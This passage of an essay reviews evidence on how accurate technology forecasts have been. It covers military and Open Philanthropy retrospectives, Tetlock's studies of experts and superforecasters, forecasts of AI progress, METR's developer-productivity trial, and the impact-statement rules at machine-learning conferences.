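Funding may also reward optimism. A grant applicant who promises quick recruitment looks better than one who predicts delay, and the investigators had already made their promises publicly in the registry. Some of those promises seem not to have been sincere forecasts, since 16 of the 281 investigators in the recruitment analysis gave themselves a 10% chance or less of finding the number of patients they had just registered as their target. They may have chosen that number because a smaller trial would have been too weak to win approval. But the survey answers went to researchers who had no money to give, and most investigators were still optimistic. Participants in the mouse study were overconfident even when offered cash prizes for accuracy. Either the optimism is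 sincere by the time a project begins, or people repeat in private what they have said in public. Finding out which would require comparing what investigators told their funders with what the same investigators would bet on.

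## 2002–2018: which forecasting methods did better

The clinical-trial investigators would have forecast their finishing dates far better by copying the rate in old registry records than by trusting their own judgement. It is harder to tell whether past figures also beat judgement in technology forecasts, because different forecasters have rarely answered the same questions. Albright's 2002 check covered a hundred predicted innovations, all from one book. Later analysts collected hundreds of old forecasts, sorted them by method and counted how many had come true.

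### What the Pentagon's contractor found

The US Defense Department hired the Tauri Group, a consultancy, to provide a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. The first project checked 310 technology forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested which of nine forecast attributes were associated with accuracy. The attributes included method, time horizon, field of technology and type of publication.

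Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured series, did better than qualitative ones, and short-horizon forecasts did better than long-horizon ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives hit rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

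The events that experts predicted, however, eventually happened more often than those predicted by any other method, though often not at the predicted time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible, since an engineer can often tell that a device is feasible without knowing who will pay for it or how soon.

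The Tauri Group then enlarged the collection to 1,055 checked forecasts. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were again more accurate than long-term ones. Because the second project extended the first, it is only partly an independent confirmation.

### Long-range forecasts, sorted by method

Mullins, who had worked on both projects, did the 2018 follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned, which covered only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, and Mullins dropped one that only quoted other people's forecasts. The other 16 included United Nations projections of city populations, two NASA studies of space technology, *The Limits to Growth* (a 1972 computer study of population and resources) and Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. They contained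 761 forecasts clear enough to check. The analysts judged the accuracy of 435 and left out the rest because they lacked time or reliable data.

The study used a fixed dictionary to interpret vague wording. "Significant" growth meant more than 15%, and "will", "should" and "likely" all counted as firm predictions. It excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen, on the grounds that these were not forecasts. That rule would have excluded almost every sentence of the 2020 impact statement on diffusion models.

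A forecast scored a hit if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the predicted date, on either side of that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts of amounts were also scored by timing. The 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, when the actual concentration was about 370. The concentration reached 380 around 2005, within the window of roughly eight years on either side, so the forecast is a hit by this rule.

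| Method | Hits | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends (extending a measured series) | 38 | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends (judging where a development is heading) | 15 | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models (simulating, say, the world economy) | 41 | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios (describing possible futures) | 40 | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% | 1 |

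Two other groups, of seven and eight forecasts, were too small to draw conclusions from. Quantitative trends did better than scenarios and expert opinion by more than chance would easily explain, but their lead over models and qualitative trends could be due to chance.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Forecasts of population came true 41% of the time, forecasts of technology 37%, and forecasts of the economy 18%.

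### One report stands for all experts

The main weakness of this comparison, as the table's last column shows, is that 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. The other came from an American intelligence report of 2000. The 16% hit rate therefore reflects almost entirely one set of panels, working in one year on one list of questions. Many of their forecasts gave dates for future inventions, some nearly fifty years away. United Nations statisticians were projecting urban populations, which change slowly and which governments already counted. The two groups would probably have had different hit rates even if they had used the same method.

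Qualitative trends have the same problem, because all 37 forecasts came from one NASA study. Quantitative trends came almost entirely from three documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* scored 68%, the United Nations city projections 43%, and a United Nations report on agriculture 20%. This spread within one method is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table. NASA also had an advantage because some of its forecasts were about its own equipment, such as the data rate of its relay satellites.

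The mix of subjects also differed by method. About half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and a tenth from quantitative trends. If economic forecasts fail at the same rate whatever the method, leaving them out would raise the success rates to about 51% for quantitative trends, 46% for models and 37% for scenarios, and halve the lead of trends over models.

The 2018 figures also contradict the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. After Mullins removed the 12 forecasts with the largest errors, 58 expert forecasts remained, and only 19 of the events they predicted had happened at all. Of the 78 events predicted from quantitative trends, 52 had happened. Either result may reflect the choice of questions more than the experts' ability.

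Another expert panel did far better on different questions. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 study whose forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) had proved right. Random guessing would do that well only about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something. But guessing would average 50% on these questions and much less on Gordon and Helmer's, where the date also had to be right.

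These studies support a modest preference for trend extrapolation where a good data series exists. None of them gave the same questions to expert panels, modellers and trend extrapolators at the same time, so they can't separate the effect of method from other factors or show how well experts would do on the questions that suit trends.

### Beating a guess

Mullins found almost the same hit rate at every horizon: 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. This seems to be a reason to trust long-range forecasts, but Fye and colleagues found a hit rate of 14% beyond ten years.

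But a 30% window widens as the horizon lengthens. A forecast ten years ahead counts as correct if the event happens in any of seven calendar years, and one thirty years ahead in any of 19. Mullins also estimated how often a random guess would pass, and the table shows those odds beside the results.

| Horizon | Years that count as a hit | A random guess passes | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
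| 10 years | 7 | 12% | 34% |
| 11–20 years | about 8–13 | 13–22% | 33% |
| 21–36 years | about 14–23 | 23–38% | 36% |

By this measure, forecasters looking ten years ahead did almost three times as well as a guesser, while those looking more than twenty years ahead did little better than a guesser. Skill seems to have depended heavily on how far ahead they looked, although the hit rate did not.

These results all depend on the random guesses used for comparison, and Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess baselines in either study convincing. Some questions have a natural baseline. If a forecaster must say whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess will be right a third of the time. "When will general immunisation be available?" has no fixed list of answers, so the analysts had to invent one.

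Mullins assumed that every event would happen within a span of 59 years, with each year equally likely. The 59 is the sum of the longest forecast in the collection, 36 years, and the largest error kept in it, 23 years. With these assumptions, the guesser scored a hit 21% of the time, averaged over all horizons from one to 36 years. A span of 100 years would have cut that to about 12%, and there is no real-world reason to prefer 59. Assuming that every event eventually happens also raises the guesser's score. Nobody who guessed a date for commercial fusion power, for example, would have scored a hit so far.

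Mullins's own comparison does not support the headline claim that every method beats an uninformed guess. Expert opinion scored 17% after outliers were removed, below the guesser's 21%. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. With 58 forecasts, expert opinion was not clearly worse, and Mullins took that as a sign that it was better.

Mullins also searched for a formula that would predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, horizon and origin, and found none. But the threshold was very high, as a formula had to account for 80% of the variation in the errors, so weaker patterns that are still useful may exist.

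### Weapons for the year 2020

The highest scores in this literature come from a study by Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in or around 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

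Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, and 36 of 38 were at least half right. Those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65 on average, and 30 of 43 were at least half right. Albright had found the same advantage for computing and communication in forecasts from 1967, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots. The three studies used different forecasts and different judges, so the pattern is probably real, though none establishes the cause.

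The 0.76 is harder to interpret. A technology counted as having arrived if, by 2020, anyone in a developed country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. Early arrival carried no penalty, so a 1996 forecast for 2020 gets full credit even if the technology appeared in 2005, whereas it fails under the 30% rule. It therefore makes little sense for Kott and Perconti to compare 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons when they argue that long-range forecasts can be quite accurate.

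They also left out statements too vague to assess and reworded the rest, changing "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" to "X will be available". The rewording makes the forecasts easier to score, but it discards what the writers had said about their confidence. The scorers came from the profession whose progress they were judging, which may have inclined them to see success.

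Kott and Perconti consider another gap perhaps far more serious. They counted only what the writers had predicted, so a military technology that appeared by 2020 but that nobody had mentioned did not lower the score. They consider such a miss as serious as a false alarm, since a country that did not foresee a weapon may first meet it in an enemy's hands. Their summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), gives the accuracy as "76% or better".

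### Forty breakthroughs and a missing telephone

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) counted failed forecasts. *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named ten emerging technologies in 2001 and ten more each year from 2003 to 2005. After consulting leading experts, its editors wrote that these technologies would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and on everyday life. Funk tested this forecast by looking up how much each technology was selling by about 2015.

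Four of the 40 technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, electronic control of power grids, biometrics such as fingerprint readers, and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Seven, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code", were too broad for anyone to have measured their markets.

Funk then searched the business press for technologies that had taken off after 2003 and passed $10 billion but weren't on any of the magazine's lists. He found eight, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), tablet computers ($60 billion) and social networking ($24 billion). The magazine mentioned smartphones only once in those years, in a warning about cell-phone viruses. On Funk's measure, its lists included four large technologies and left out at least eight.

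Funk's explanation is that the editors asked university researchers, who recommended what they and their colleagues were working on. Many of the picks, such as metabolomics and glycomics, are research fields. Smartphones and tablets were products built largely from existing parts, so a list of exciting laboratory work would tend to leave them out. If he is right, relying on researchers to foresee the effects of research in general is risky. But he had no list from another group, such as engineers in industry, to compare with the magazine's.

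Sales are a crude measure of a technology's impact. They include money that people would otherwise have spent on ordinary phones and laptops, and they ignore harm. For example, the thousands of image models that hobbyists adapted to depict real women would barely show up in a market report. The result also depends on when sales are measured. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk looked, and has since produced the chatbots now in general use. Funk argues that forecasts are little help in deciding what to fund if they take more than ten or fifteen years to come true. That is reasonable for investors, but less so for people worried about a technology's eventual effects.

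He also concludes that the magazine, with a 10% success rate, did much worse than Kahn and Wiener, who achieved 40% or more. But the magazine's picks had to become huge industries to count as successes, a test that few of Kahn and Wiener's successes would pass. The innovations they forecast only had to arrive.

### Extending a trend, step by step

Funk suggests instead watching components that improve steadily and asking what they will make affordable. For decades the number of transistors on a processor, bits on a memory chip and pixels on a camera chip doubled every 18 to 24 months. The large technologies all benefited from faster chips, cheaper memory or a faster internet, whether or not the magazine had identified them. He proposes this as a hypothesis for others to test because, like Albright, he found the pattern after seeing which technologies succeeded.

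An example shows how much such a trend can tell a forecaster. Suppose that in 2003 a flash memory chip holds 128 megabytes, and the forecaster wants to know what one will hold in 2015. The rule is:

future capacity = present capacity × 2^(years ahead ÷ years per doubling)

If capacity doubles every two years, it will double six times in twelve years, and the chip will hold 128 × 64 = 8,192 megabytes, or about 8 gigabytes. If it doubles every 18 months, it will double eight times, and the chip will hold 128 × 256 = 32,768 megabytes, or about 32 gigabytes.

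The two answers differ by a factor of four, but the dates they imply are only three years apart. The 8-gigabyte chip arrives in 2015 on the slower trend and in 2012 on the faster one. A forecaster who said 2015 when the truth was 2012 would pass the 30% rule, which allows an error of 3.6 years on a twelve-year horizon. When something grows this fast, a large error in the amount shifts the date only a little. That may be one reason why quantitative methods did best at predicting dates.

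A forecaster can also predict, without much risk, which products a trend will make possible. A pocket device with 8 to 32 gigabytes can hold a music collection, thousands of photographs and many programs, so in 2003 it was sensible to expect someone to sell one. This still predicts only that the product will arrive, and it fails if the trend stops, as it did for the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

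The series does not help predict what people will do with such devices. Smartphones, tablets and wearable devices such as fitness trackers all depended on the same improvements in processors, memory and displays, but 2015 sales were $400 billion for smartphones, $60 billion for tablets and $14 billion for wearable devices. Even a perfect forecast of memory capacity would not have shown that smartphone sales would be almost thirty times those of wearable devices. It would have been even less useful for predicting whether people would use their phones to hail taxis, or how carrying one would affect a fourteen-year-old.

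Extrapolation needs past data, and in 2003 nobody could have measured the effects of a product that did not exist. Once people start using a technology, some of its effects can be measured and extrapolated too. For example, repeating the 2019 count of deepfake videos could have shown how fast the problem was growing, and that trend could have been projected forward provided that the makers, the platforms and the law went on behaving as before.

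## 2005–2026: which kinds of forecaster did better

There is usually no past data from which to extrapolate a new technology's uses and effects, so forecasting them depends on judgment. Armstrong argued in 1980 that being close to the work does little to improve that judgment. He called his theory "seer-sucker" because he claimed that somebody will pay a person who claims to foresee the future, however strong the evidence that nobody can. He wrote that expertise stops helping beyond a low level, which people can reach quickly, and that more of it may even do harm.

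One experiment he cites, by Austin Grigg, shows the pattern. Psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in some personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates. Even a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for predicting the stock market forecast 90 turns between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 right.

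But perhaps nobody can forecast share prices with any skill. Testing Armstrong's claim properly required asking specialists and outsiders the same questions, with the possible answers fixed in advance.

### Specialists against outsiders

Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, shifts in policy and the state of the economy. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than people who drew on many ideas.

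Reviewers often misreported this as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Hardly any of the study's forecasts looked more than five years ahead, so it also did not show that forecasting beyond that is futile. Even the forecasts that Tetlock classed as long-term mostly ran three to five years, according to Muehlhauser.

A few of the original questions did look further ahead, and by 2022 it was possible to check the 25-year forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other asked which borders would change. Lower Brier scores are better:

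| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Giving every question the overall base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Nuclear weapons specialists were clearly better than the others, mainly at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones, but specialists on borders had no advantage. Accuracy also fell about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons as forecasts reached further ahead.

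The contrast suggests that expertise helps more with forecasting when a technology will arrive than with forecasting what a society will do. Forecasting a new nuclear power is partly the first kind of task, because a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, so somebody who knows the engineering can see how far a country has got. Forecasting a border change is much closer to the second, because a border may move when a government falls or an army wins.

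The study is small for the conclusions drawn from it. Only 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of those 47 counted as nuclear specialists. Only three of the countries they rated became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' lead depends heavily on their ratings of those three. The forecasters also answered in a hurry, on a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

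### Superforecasters and their short horizons

Tetlock next looked for good forecasters without assuming that specialists were the best candidates. The Good Judgment Project, which he ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, took part in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on questions about world events and could revise them until the answer was known. Each year the project put the top 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. Few of them specialised in the subjects they forecast.

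Among thousands of forecasters, some will reach the top 2% by luck. But most superforecasters stayed near the top the following year, which lucky guessers would not have done.

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than a group that was already well above average. They were also more open-minded, spent longer deliberating and updated their forecasts more. Intelligence helped but was not the dominant factor. These are correlations, so adopting the same habits might not make a forecaster more accurate. The evidence is stronger that training in probability and working in teams improve accuracy, because the project randomly assigned volunteers to them.

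Most of the questions, however, ran for only one to six months, and some of the superforecasters' skill lay in revising their forecasts during that time. Suppose two people give a 40% chance to an event that does happen six months later. Halfway through, news arrives that makes it likely, and only one of them revises, to 90%. If scores are averaged over the whole period, the one who revised scores about 0.19 and the other scores 0.36 (lower is better), although neither knew more at the start. A researcher who writes an impact statement submits it once, usually before there is any news to react to.

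### Famous futurists

Some individuals have forecast much further ahead under their own names, and the people who score them disagree widely. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called the record of past futurists "fine" after commissioning a check of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He was answering the objection that futurists' failures make all long-range thinking worthless, so he needed to show only that their record was not hopeless.

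A software engineer published a much harsher scoring the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the names himself, and found hit rates of 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely for him to score.

The disagreement comes partly from looking at different people, and much of the rest comes from how generously the scorer reads a prediction. Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions came true, and an admirer supported that figure with a list on Wikipedia. The engineer scored the same list at 7%. He accused futurists and some of their defenders of counting vaguely similar outcomes as successes. The standards also differed, because a record can show that foresight is possible and still be far too poor to plan by.

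The engineer also scored people whose predictions had impressed him, among them the early leaders of Microsoft and a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google. They had deep knowledge of one field and learned from their mistakes, while the weak futurists applied one grand idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. This fits Tetlock's finding about big ideas but is more favourable to specialists. It is also weaker evidence than Tetlock's, because the engineer picked these people from memory, and people more easily remember forecasters who turned out right. Microsoft's leaders, like Bell's associates a century earlier, could also help build the future they described.

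### AI as a test of specialists

Forecasts about AI make a better test, because many of them are numerical and came due quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

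| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were unlikely, but the specialists gave them an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

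The specialists' advantage did not extend to the questions on green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and green technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on green technology, where it was slow.

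The specialists may have known more about AI, or they may have been keener on new technology, like the investigators who were too hopeful about their own clinical trials. The four AI results don't show which explanation is right. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extension of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend extension.

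Specialists don't always forecast better on AI either. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated the scores, and experts underestimated them by even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). "Expert" covers very different people, from academics who publish at conferences to researchers who think about advanced AI full time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about how soon powerful AI will come.

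AI researchers' forecasts in surveys have also been uneven. In 2016, 352 of them gave dates for 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates and found them "just right" overall. But researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was still years away from writing a high school history essay, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. In December 2024, over a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

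### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked a broader set of forecasts from 2025 and 2026, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists results like these:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
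| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

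(The hours in the third row measure how long the task would take a skilled person.)

The further a group was from the work, the more it tended to underestimate progress. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts did so less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

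Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he hedged between the new pace and the old one. He also thought in percentage points, so a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% looked trivial, although on a steady exponential curve that is as big a step as rising from 10% to 20%.

Unlike academic specialists, company leaders see models months before the public does and decide when to release them. They were therefore partly forecasting their own behaviour, which American agencies also did best in their environmental impact statements. Company leaders also have a motive to sound optimistic, which would have improved their scores in a year when progress kept beating expectations. If AI had stalled in 2025, superforecasters would probably have scored best and company leaders worst. AI progress has been underestimated for years, so luck is a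 less likely explanation for the leaders' scores, but there has not yet been a slowdown to test whether they would notice one.

Over a single year, forecasters have done reasonably well. For 2025, the median forecast on FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

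An earlier contest suggests that people do not always expect too little from AI. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, offered prizes for predicting AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

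### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2026, the best generalist forecaster may be an AI system. That summer, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest to forecast a wide variety of events, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI systems were statistically level with skilled forecasters on its test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

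*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems lost by 12 points, so adding members to a group helps only if they are good enough.

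Researchers who must foresee the effects of their work need answers to conditional questions about what will happen if they release it. They also need to know whether the release would cause any harm that followed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Nobody has yet established how well current systems answer them. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a society.

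Even the best forecasters, human and AI, made the usual mistake of underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one in September.

### What AI did to the people using it

Most of these scores concern what a system can do or how much money it brings in. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran one of the few experiments in which people forecast an effect on users and researchers then measured it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided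 whether they could use AI on each task.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, had expected it to take 62. Although they knew the technology and had read a detailed description of the study, they did no better than the economists. The programmers' forecast was the closest, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but they too expected AI to save time. Even after finishing the work, they believed it had saved them a fifth of their time, so using the tools had hardly corrected their forecast.

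The forecasters had some excuse, because the available base rates came from a different kind of work. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programming by 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks, one of which was to build a very simple web server. The study also had only sixteen programmers, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) began a larger follow-up experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took part and were 18% faster with AI, while 47 newcomers were 4% faster. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. They are also probably too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026 but considers its figures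 very weak evidence of how much.

If the 18% is about right, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was more accurate for the following winter's tools than for the ones they had at the time. Todd found much the same error among company leaders. The follow-up also shows that effects are hard to measure once people depend on a technology, because few will agree to go without it for the comparison.

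### Insiders and effects on society

Forecasts of effects on a whole society are harder still to score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much AI would add to the danger of a man-made epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most specialists did not expect such models before 2030, but tests in 2025 showed that one already existed.

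The specialists forecast an arrival date and missed it by years, though it concerned AI and not their own field. The fivefold increase in risk is a forecast of effects, and it may never be scored. As with the bird flu papers, a few years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence about the forecast, since the chance of five years without one is about 93% if the risk is 1.5% a year and 98.5% if it is 0.3%.

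In its 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions, such as those about benchmark scores, and their views about disasters by 2100. Their short-term records therefore give little help in judging their long-term estimates.

The only advantage insiders have shown is in judging what a technology will be able to do in the next year or two, and a tendency toward optimism could explain part of it. No study so far shows that the people who build a technology foresee its effects better than informed outsiders. Wise found no benefit from expertise in the specific field in predictions made before 1940. In METR's trial, machine-learning experts did no better than economists, and both did worse than the people whose work the trial measured. As Todd points out, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects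 on employment and economic growth. Nearly everyone agreed on this, however, so it doesn't show which kind of forecaster judges better.

This mainly reflects a lack of evidence, because hardly anyone has asked a technology's makers and outsiders the same questions about society and then waited to see who was right. The institute's 2022 tournament did ask about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and about the share of the American economy made up of software and information services. The answers to those questions are due in 2030.

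## 2018–2026: machine-learning authors write impact statements

In 2018 twelve computing researchers proposed that peer reviewers make authors discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. They posted the proposal on a blog and later republished it as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They compared their field to a medical profession that writes about the benefits of treatments and ignores the side effects.

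They expected authors to object that nobody can predict every use of a new technique. They replied that authors already predict uses when they promise benefits, especially in grant applications, so asking for the same effort on harm was fair. They also thought many uses were easy to foresee, and wrote that it had been obvious for years that self-driving cars could severely disrupt the job market. But that disruption had not happened by 2018, so the example did not show that the prediction was right.

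Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. Under this rule, a reviewer in 2020 could have asked Ho and colleagues about sexual fakes, since the press had already reported how common such fakes were. Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject papers likely to do more harm than good, though they thought funders should be very critical of such projects. They also foresaw that some authors would paste the same "boilerplate" into paper after paper, and considered even that better than saying nothing.

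### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS adopted the idea for its 2020 conference and linked to the proposal from its website. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject one on ethical grounds, so authors could not easily tell how much the statement mattered. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, and found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement.

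A year later the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed possible negative effects, but could answer "no" without being rejected for it. Any discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

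Most authors then stopped writing statements. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched all the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of 2,334 (33%). Their search could have missed some, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found no discussion in any of them.

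By 2026 three leading machine-learning conferences had settled on different rules:

| Conference | What authors must provide on social effects | The least they can write |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | An answer to a checklist question; any discussion can go anywhere in the paper | A short answer with a reason |
| ICML 2026 | A separate impact statement, outside the page limit | Two ready-made sentences |
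| ICLR 2027 (papers submitted in September 2026) | Nothing, though the organisers recommend an ethics statement for papers that raise concerns | Nothing |

ICML provides a standard sentence that authors may use if their work has only the usual consequences of machine-learning research. It says that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves readers from reading made-up concerns, but they can't tell whether an author thought hard and found nothing to report or didn't think about the consequences at all. ICLR does require a statement from every author, but it covers the use of AI tools in preparing the paper rather than the consequences of the research.

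The NeurIPS code of ethics lists areas of particular concern, including weapons, security holes, discrimination, surveillance, deception and damage to the environment. Under deception, it mentions impersonating public figures. Sexual images of private people, the misuse that Ho and colleagues missed, would have to come under the more general words "harassment" and "abuse".

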